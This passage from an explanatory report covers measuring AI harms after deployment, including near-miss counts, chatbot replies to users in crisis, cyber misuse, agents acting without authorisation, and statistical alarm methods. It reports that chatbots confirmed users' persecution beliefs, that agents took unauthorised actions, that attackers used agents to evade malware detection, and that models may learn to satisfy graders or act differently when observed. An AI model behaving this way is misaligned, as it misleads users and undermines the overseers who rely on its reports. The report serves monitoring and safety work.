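Near misses are a useful compromise because each one reveals a real failure and there are usually more of them than injuries. A count of independent events fluctuates by roughly its square root. If a month averages four injuries and 400 near misses, the injury count will vary by about two, or 50%, and the near-miss count by about 20, or 5%. A real increase is therefore detectable much sooner in the near misses.

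Near-miss counts are easy to misread because they can fall while injuries rise. Suppose a chatbot sends a pharmacy 100 wrong doses a month. In the first month the pharmacists catch 98, and the other two each injure a child. The next month the pharmacists are short of staff and catch only 90, so near misses fall from 98 to 90 while injuries rise from two to ten. The better indicator is the share of dangerous outputs that somebody catches, which requires counting both near misses and injuries.

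Public records of near misses are sparse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 9,218 incidents but only 5,312 hazards in the OECD's news-based monitor. The OECD defines hazards as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If near misses outnumber injuries, most of them never reach the news. The hazard count is also an imprecise measure of near misses, because the monitor includes articles about general vulnerabilities.

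### Users in mental distress

The best public figures on exposure come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, a common estimate at the time, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

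OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% contain signs of attachment. The two figures for suicide are not directly comparable, because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates. Suppose, for example, that 150 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 135 people correctly and about 499 wrongly, so nearly four in five flags are false. If an update causes it to wrongly flag 0.6% of everyone else, the total number of flags rises from about 634 to about 734, although nobody's mental health has changed. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, so its later figures may not be comparable with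 these.

On behaviour, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65% since August 2025. It did not publish the rate in real traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people in crisis still received a poor reply. Judgements of whether a reply falls short are also uncertain, since clinicians rating the same replies agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI has still used these indicators to decide what to test, adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

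None of these figures measures what happened to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to doing so by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, grouped descriptions of the results.

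Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Some 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of traffic. The overall rate would therefore fall if software's share of traffic grew, even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

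Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had taken an action they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the same chat to say so. Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so a complaints system would miss them too.

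Some features of the conversations could serve as leading indicators. Actual disempowerment was more common when users were vulnerable or depended on Claude to function, and the associations were strongest when users felt strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority over them. Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they could not establish whether attachment came before the harm or grew along with it.

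The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "severe" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one. Evidence about trends is weaker still. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise may be due to new models released shortly before or to a change in the mix of people who leave ratings, and the two explanations cannot be separated with these data.

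### Use of models in cyberattacks

The main difficulty in tracking cyber misuse is estimating the total number of attackers, because they hide their activity. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

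That figure is a share of only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. It could rise because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at catching dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered.

The score adds its components, although calculating expected harm would require multiplying them. If someone builds working malware but has no known victim, multiplying would give zero, while adding still gives a positive score. The score is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it does not estimate how much damage they will do.

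In the study, the strongest marker of a high-risk account was asking for help with lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in the same network). Only 54 of the 832 accounts did so, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that gap may exist because the score already counts what the model contributed. The number of techniques an account used and its technical skill correlated only weakly with the score (0.27 and 0.28). An espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and carried out much of it without human help.

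Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common such attacks are. They do suggest indicators for uplift, the report's term for the additional harm that attackers can do with AI. The report assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. For speed, a team could track the time from first access to serious compromise. In one case, attackers went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. For scale, the team could count victims per operation. After breaching one software company, attackers extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

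Two cases in Anthropic's report also show how familiar indicators can fail. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. A security company could therefore count more and more detections while the attackers still got through. In the other case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so the victim would look like the attacker in the provider's records.

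The provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and notes that threat actors may switch models at different points in their work. If one company's count of malicious accounts falls, they may have moved to a competitor or an open-weight model.

Combining data on model use with data from victims helps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on use of Google's Gemini models, breach investigations by Google's Mandiant unit and the group's own research. It reported in May that attackers were moving to industrial-scale use of AI. According to dig.watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the group also found a criminal with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes AI helped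 to develop the exploit. The criminal planned to use it to bypass two-factor authentication in a mass attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by discovering the exploit. Such a near miss is valuable evidence of what attackers can now do, but we can only guess how many victims the attack would have had.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent exceeds its instructions when it takes an action that nobody authorised. For example, a clinic might ask its agent to draft a medicine order and find that the agent has sent it. Published rates are scarcer for this risk than for the other two, but the software an agent uses often records its actions, which helps with monitoring.

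A team can measure exposure by counting the agents that have access to powerful tools. The UK AI Security Institute's count of public servers that can make payments is one such indicator. It is a leading indicator, but it measures what agents could do rather than what they did. Outsiders also lack a good denominator for calculating rates, because, as Rao and colleagues found, identifiers for agents are not yet standardised.

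To monitor behaviour, the team needs a written list of what the agent may do, since no classifier or reviewer can recognise an unauthorised action without one. The team also has to decide whether to measure unauthorised actions per action or per task. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being unauthorised, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for a task with 50 actions and 39% for one with 500. The rate per task will therefore rise as people give agents longer jobs, even if the agents do not change. The team needs the rate per action to see whether the agents have changed, but the person who assigned the job cares about the rate per task.

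Actions that a permission check blocks are the natural near misses to track. A rise in blocked actions could mean that agents are overstepping more often or that someone tightened the rules, so the team should record rule changes alongside the count. It should also record whether the agent stopped after the block or tried another route. Human approval is harder to measure, because an approval rate of 99% is good news only if people read the requests. A deployer can test whether they do by inserting a few harmless but clearly unauthorised requests and counting how many get rejected.

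Refunds, restored backups and disputed payments are indicators of harm that are hard to manipulate, because the agent's provider does not control the records they leave.

### Key risk indicators, key control indicators and lines

Risk can rise without a rise in harm if safeguards improve at the same time. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend pairing a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable proxy for the risk, with a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. Both depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a society or company decides not to exceed. When a KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI has to meet a threshold of its own.

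The medical chatbot shows how the three quantities fit together. Let s be the share of draft answers that contain a dangerous dose (the KRI) and c the share of those that the filter blocks (the KCI). Then

**expected harm per day = number of uses × s × (1 − c) × chance of harm × severity**

Suppose the provider will tolerate a total of six days in hospital for each day of operation. With one million uses a day, a 2% chance that a dangerous draft causes harm if it gets past the filter, and an average hospital stay of three days, the share of drafts that are dangerous and get through, s × (1 − c), must not exceed one in 10,000. The filter therefore has to block at least 80% of dangerous drafts if five in 10,000 drafts are dangerous, and at least 90% if ten in 10,000 are.

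If the number of uses doubles and nothing else changes, a filter facing five dangerous drafts in 10,000 has to block 90% of them instead of 80%. A filter that met the old threshold can become inadequate even though neither it nor the model has got worse. For volatile risks, a provider therefore has to recalculate the thresholds whenever exposure changes.

Campos and colleagues developed their scheme mainly for the abilities of new models. One example of a key risk indicator is a set of hacking tasks. Experts judge that a model able to do these tasks would raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The method works equally well for the results of models in use, as long as someone sets the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it, as in US aviation, where the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion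 flight hours. They found that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a related scheme of coloured lines, in which a red line marks an intolerable outcome and a yellow line gives early warning. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a company can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone it has to strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone it has to suspend development, deployment or both.

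Shanghai AI Lab applied the lines to models' test results, but a provider could draw them on any level of the ladder. The choice of level matters more than the colours. A red line on the number of injured children is easy to justify, but the indicator reaches it only after children have been hurt. For harms that are severe or spread quickly, the lines belong on behaviour or near misses.

### Separating exposure from harm

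Thresholds show whether a risk is too high, but not whether it is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues classify trends by comparing two periods. Analysts first write a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" They then estimate total harm and exposure in each period and divide harm by exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
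|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep watching the safeguards | Receding: continue as before |

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the trend is "unclassifiable", which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a legitimate finding.

Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 57% of its earlier level (1.7 ÷ 3), so the trend counts as mitigating. The AI Incident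 Database contained two matching records in 2024 and twelve in 2025, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The totals are less reliable than the method. Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every company's chatbot in both years, so their exposure trend reflects only growth in the number of users. Their failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent average traffic, so their count of harmful conversations is probably too high. This bias would cancel out in a comparison between years if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. After roughly accounting for uncertainty in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

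The label also leaves out scale. Harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million in a year labelled mitigating, so a red line on total harm could still be appropriate. A more serious weakness for volatile risks is that the method compares whole periods, so it misses any spike that begins and ends within one. It also works poorly for deliberate attacks. It could not classify cyberattacks because attackers do not report their use of AI and failed attempts leave few public records.

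### How indicators mislead

Indicators of large-scale effects are the least developed. Rao and colleagues found no settled way to measure these effects for AI, and participants in the NIST workshops were still asking how to define "impact". Research on how AI affects well-being is fairly new, and little is known about how an organisation could use measures of well-being. Incident records do not fill the gap because they miss harm spread thinly over many people. One workshop participant pointed to finance as an example for other fields. Finance uses detailed models of how threats unfold to find indicators of harm.

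Existing indicators can also lose their value through use, because a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control (Goodhart's law). User approval is one example. In data from Sharma and colleagues, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users regretted an action received a lower share than average. Approval therefore fails as a warning when people do not realise that something has gone wrong, and a company that trained its model to maximise approval could make the problem worse.

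Sharma and colleagues tested part of this concern. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will favour, to pick the best. The chosen replies were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the average reply, so this training signal did little to either encourage or reduce disempowerment.

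A safety measure can also become less reliable when a model is trained on it. OpenAI uses its guidelines on mental health both to train its models and to measure their progress, so some of the improvement may reflect a model that has learned to satisfy the grader. A separate check partly addresses this concern. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

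People prefer data that is easy to collect, which participants in NIST's workshop called the streetlight effect. This preference distorts indicators before anyone has a reason to game them. For example, an attacker's techniques are easy to count because security teams have a standard catalogue of them, MITRE ATT&CK. But the catalogue had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself, which is what made the most dangerous campaign in Anthropic's data so dangerous. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is now discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

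Several changes would make the indicators more reliable. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and provider data for harms that are too common, diffuse or private for incident reports. A survey could ask a random sample of people whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice and what happened next, which would provide a denominator and include users of open-weight models. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so other companies can measure the same thing in the same way. Providers could also keep one indicator out of training and staff targets, to check whether the others still track harm. When a provider changes a classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. In the invented example of users in crisis, this comparison would immediately show that the extra 100 flags came from the update.

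## How to tell a real change from noise

Suppose complaints about dangerous doses from the medical chatbot double in a month. Twice as many parents may be using it, a newspaper story may have prompted people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored, or the chatbot may have become more dangerous. The number of reports depends on all three:

**expected reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports**

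Dividing the number of harm reports by the number of uses, where that number is known, corrects only for growth in use. The resulting rate still depends on both how often harm occurs and how willing people are to report it.

News coverage can distort the count badly. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's news-based monitor for their example of chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, their estimate of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all the increase came from two records, one about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users and the other about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

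### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Providers can avoid relying on reports by running a classifier over every conversation. In the earlier example of users in crisis, nearly four in five flags were false, and the share is higher still for rarer harms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In 100 million conversations:

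- 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 990 of them.
- 99,999,000 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 100,000 of them.

Only about 1% of the flags are real. If one conversation in ten were harmful, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be real.

The false flags also hide trends. If the number of harmful conversations doubles, the total number of flags rises by only about 1%, which a tiny change in the classifier's error rate could also cause.

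A second classifier with the same accuracy would raise the share of flags that are real to about 91%, if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two language models often misclassify the same conversations, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. Human review of a random sample of flags is more dependable. In a sample of 2,000, reviewers should find about 20 real cases before the doubling and 39 after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The classifier's misses are harder to study, since only 10 harmful conversations are among the 99.9 million unflagged ones.

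### The cumulative sum test

Counts also fluctuate by chance. If the chatbot generates an average of 20 independent reports a week, most weeks will have between 11 and 29. If the average rises to 30, nearly half of weeks will still fall within that range, so a team that waits for an extreme week may miss the change for the first week or two.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test instead adds up small excesses. Factories have used it since the 1950s, and *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, a review of software for spotting disease outbreaks, found it to be the most common method for detecting changes over time. The sum starts at zero, and each week the team calculates

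**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)**

Here x(t) is the week's count and k is a reference value between the normal average and the raised average that the team wants to detect. Counts below k pull the sum down, but never below zero, so low counts from a quiet year do not offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when S(t) passes a threshold, h.

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula for k when events are independent. For a normal average λ₀ and a raised average λ₁,

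**k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)**

For a rise from 20 to 30, k is 10 / ln(1.5), or about 24.7. After the rise, the sum climbs by an average of 30 − 24.7 = 5.3 a week and passes a threshold of 20 after about four weeks. In this invented example, the average rises in week 4:

| Week | Reports | Reports − k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −6.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 21 | −3.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | +3.3 | 3.3 |
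| 5 | 33 | +8.3 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 28 | +3.3 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 31 | +6.3 | 21.2 (alarm) |

Together, these counts trigger the alarm, even though none of them exceeds 20 by more than three standard deviations, a common cut-off for a single extreme value.

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The approximate figures for this example are:

| Threshold h | Average delay after a rise to 30 | Average time between false alarms |
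|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 weeks | 9 months |
| 10 | 2.5 weeks | 5 to 6 years |
| 20 | 4.4 weeks | 300 years |

The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on how many indicators the team watches. A provider that tracks 1,000 independent indicators would get more than three false alarms a week at a threshold of 10, but only one every four months at a threshold of 20, which would look far too cautious for a single indicator. Teams often start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a test on veterinarians' weekly reports with k and h set to give one false alarm every 52 weeks.

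The test has weaknesses that matter for volatile risks. It is tuned to detect a rise of a given size, so if the average rises only from 20 to 23, which is still below k, the sum keeps falling back to zero and an alarm may take years. The test also assumes constant use, but a team that knows how use has changed can multiply k by the ratio of current to baseline use. If use grows by half, k becomes 37, and 30 reports a week no longer count as a rise.

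Small errors in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the baseline estimate is 20 but the true average is 22, a threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about once a year instead of once every five or six years. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts with estimated baselines and found that 40–60% of them gave false alarms more often than intended. They cite earlier advice to collect at least 200 baseline observations, which would take almost four years of weekly counts. A provider may replace its model several times in that period.

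Heidema and colleagues raise the threshold enough to cover the uncertainty in the baseline. A version of their method that also used knowledge of the disease detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm in 2017–2023 reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among returning travellers. Existing methods gave more false alarms. The higher threshold delays detection, especially for a new product with a short history.

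An alarm shows that the count has changed but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the test to maternity records and found that 27 newborns in one year had low scores on a standard health check, ten more than expected. The paper recommends checking the data for errors before investigating the care. For a chatbot, that would mean looking for a changed classifier, a new complaint form or a duplicated file before investigating the model.

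### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst tests the data once, at a fixed sample size. If a test with a 5% false alarm rate is repeated on fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Repeated tests on the same growing dataset are less independent, but false alarms still accumulate. Analysts can require stronger evidence at each test, but standard corrections don't account for the overlap in data between tests, so they make real changes needlessly slow to detect.

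Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that an analyst can check after every observation. Their "risk" is a model's average loss, where a loss is a score for each error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the loss on a sample with known correct answers, and calculate an upper bound U on the true risk.
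2. After release, update a lower bound L(t) on the average risk so far whenever new correct answers arrive.
3. Raise an alarm when L(t) > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the team will tolerate.

If the average risk never rises by more than ε, the probability of *ever* raising an alarm is at most δ, which the team chooses in advance (5%, for example). The guarantee requires independent observations and losses with a known maximum, but it does not depend on how the data change. The correct answers can arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

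The mathematics behind the guarantee resembles betting. A gambler starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that the risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. An analyst who raises the alarm at 20 coins therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

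Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that would ignore harmless changes in the data. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested for a 10% increase in errors. Only shifting and warping the digits consistently set off the alarm, although to a person this looked like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set it off. A team that watched only for unusual inputs could have raised alarms over harmless changes. Because the experiments used simulated changes and known correct answers, they do not show how well the method works on injuries or fraud.

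A running average also responds slowly to a change after a long safe period. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 10%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average would take another 125 weeks to reach the 6% limit. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. The team gives up the lifetime guarantee, but false alarms are at least 1/δ steps apart on average, which is 100 weeks with weekly tests and δ = 1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for sudden changes, which detects larger increases in risk sooner on average.

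### Finding groups that suffer more harm

A stable average can hide a serious problem for one group. A chatbot might become safer for most users while giving wrong dosage advice more often to parents who write in Spanish. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test for such differences using only individual reports and the make-up of the system's user population.

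For each group, the test checks whether the group's share of reports, μ, exceeds βμ₀, where μ₀ is its share of users and β is a chosen factor. If 10% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish and β is 1.75, the test looks for evidence that they file more than 17.5% of reports. It runs after every report and requires stronger evidence when there are more groups.

A group's over-representation in reports does not prove that it suffers greater harm, because some groups report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average. If the group is over-represented by a factor of β, its risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The reports alone cannot establish b, and a news story aimed at one group could raise it suddenly.

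Dai and colleagues first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% chance of any false alarm. With β = 2, a test built on the betting idea flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The result is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for and had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

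Their second test used 2019 data on about 183,000 rejected mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. The researchers counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group, and the groups it flagged had on average 1.65 to 1.70 times the typical risk. With β = 1.8, it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports.

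A faster test, whose guarantee holds only approximately in small samples, was less reliable. In one setting (β = 1.6, with financially weaker applicants more likely to report), the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Dai and colleagues recommend starting the betting test with a low β and raising it gradually, which gives early warnings without losing the betting test's guarantee.

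The method detects differences between groups, so it will miss a chatbot that becomes equally dangerous for everyone. It also requires data on the makeup of the user population, which a provider may not have and may have good privacy reasons not to collect.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators face a similar problem, since they receive reports of side effects but often do not know how many people took each drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) avoids this by comparing reports with other reports. A table of invented complaints about chatbots shows how it works:

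| | Reports of dangerous doses | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

**PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]**

Dangerous doses make up 3% of the reports about Chatbot A and 1% of those about other chatbots, so the ratio is 3. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* lists the usual criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is about 31 here.

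The ratio has worked reasonably well for drugs. In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency applied it to old reports to see whether it would have revealed known problems sooner. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports that it did so in about 54% of cases in which the database held a clinically important report.

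Most harms never reach such a database. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), compared official reports with studies that looked for side effects intensively. Across most of the hospital studies, a median of 95% of serious reactions went unreported. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors had reported only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. In those cases a doctor usually suspected a drug, whereas a parent who misread a chatbot's answer may never mention the chatbot to anyone.

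Uniform under-reporting leaves the ratio unchanged but weakens the evidence. If only a tenth of the reports in the table had arrived, the counts would be 3, 97, 10 and 990. The ratio would still be 3, but chi-squared would fall to about 3.1 and the signal would disappear.

Uneven reporting changes the ratio. If a news story tripled the dose complaints about Chatbot A, the ratio would rise to about 8.5 without any change in harm. If instead 1,000 customers complained about its prices, the share of dose complaints would halve and the ratio would drop to 1.5, below the threshold. Low reporting rates also make trends unreliable, because a rise in reporting from 5% to 10% of harms would double the count even if the number of harms stayed the same.

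Even with perfect reporting, the ratio cannot show how common a harm is. It also fails when all chatbots share a flaw, since the comparison group gets worse along with the product under suspicion.

### Missing and late ground truth

These methods need some record of what happened, which often arrives late. Suppose half of all poisonings reach a database within a week and the rest take a month. If cases rise from 20 to 30, the database will show only 15 after the first week, which looks like a fall. The team can correct for this by dividing the count by the share of cases that usually arrives in that time (15 / 0.5 = 30), as long as the reporting delay has not changed.

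Often nobody records whether an output was right. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for clinical models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's risk. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. It does not cover language models, which are harder to monitor because their outputs vary and their prompts change.

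What a team can infer without correct answers depends on what has changed. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer does not, as when a hospital starts treating older patients. Tests on the inputs alone can detect this.
- In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, like flu in winter, while patients with that outcome look the same as before. Tests can often estimate the size of the change from the model's predictions.
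- In concept drift, the same input calls for a different answer, for example after a new medical guideline. Inputs alone reveal nothing, because they have not changed.

Even a clear shift in the inputs does not show that anyone is worse off. Dolin and colleagues recommend also testing for a drop in performance and then searching for the patients it affects. This requires at least some correct answers to compare with the AI's outputs, and they suggest two ways to manage with fewer. One is to use surrogates, such as billing codes, laboratory results or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Surrogates are available sooner but can stop tracking the true outcome. The other is active labelling, in which experts check the cases most likely to be informative. For the medical chatbot, doctors might review answers on which two models disagree about the dose.

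A team can also combine many cheap machine judgements with a few expert ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. In its simplest form, their estimate is

**error rate = machine-judged rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − machine-judged rate) on checked cases**

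Suppose an AI judge marks 3% of 10,000 answers as dangerous. Doctors check another 200 answers and find that 2.5% are dangerous, while the judge marks 4% of the same 200. The corrected estimate of the share of dangerous answers is 3% + (2.5% − 4%) = 1.5%. The correction removes the judge's average bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, though an inaccurate judge delays the alarm.

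Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one expert answer and 15 unchecked cases at each step. From step 200, they added questions that the model could not answer. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for expert answers alone. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised the alarm at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no correct answers never raised an alarm.

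Machine judgements thus shortened the delay, but most of it remained. The correction also works only if the checked cases are a random sample of all cases. Parents who agree to a follow-up call about their child's medicine may differ from those who do not, and the parents of the most seriously ill children may be the hardest to reach.

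## How to trace a harm back to an AI output

Suppose tests have confirmed that a poison centre's figures show a real rise in children taking too much painkiller. The medical chatbot may be responsible, but so may a bad flu season, or a manufacturer that has started selling a more concentrated syrup. Each would raise the count in the same way, so before blaming the chatbot, an investigator has to determine whether the harm would have occurred without its output.

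Whether the harm would have happened without the output depends on what would have replaced it. If the chatbot had refused to reply, one parent might have read the label correctly, and another might have found the same wrong dose on a website. Comparing the output with no reply measures the effect of using the chatbot, while comparing it with a correct reply measures the effect of the mistake. The question can also mislead when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If a grandmother and the chatbot both recommended the same overdose, the child would have received it even if one of them hadn't, yet both contributed.

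Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an AI output, so researchers compare a group of people who received the output with a group who didn't. The comparison is most reliable when people are assigned to the groups at random.

### Randomised trials and the evidence on loneliness

Without random assignment, a study may find a link between chatbot use and loneliness but not be able to tell whether one causes the other. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or other circumstances explain the link.

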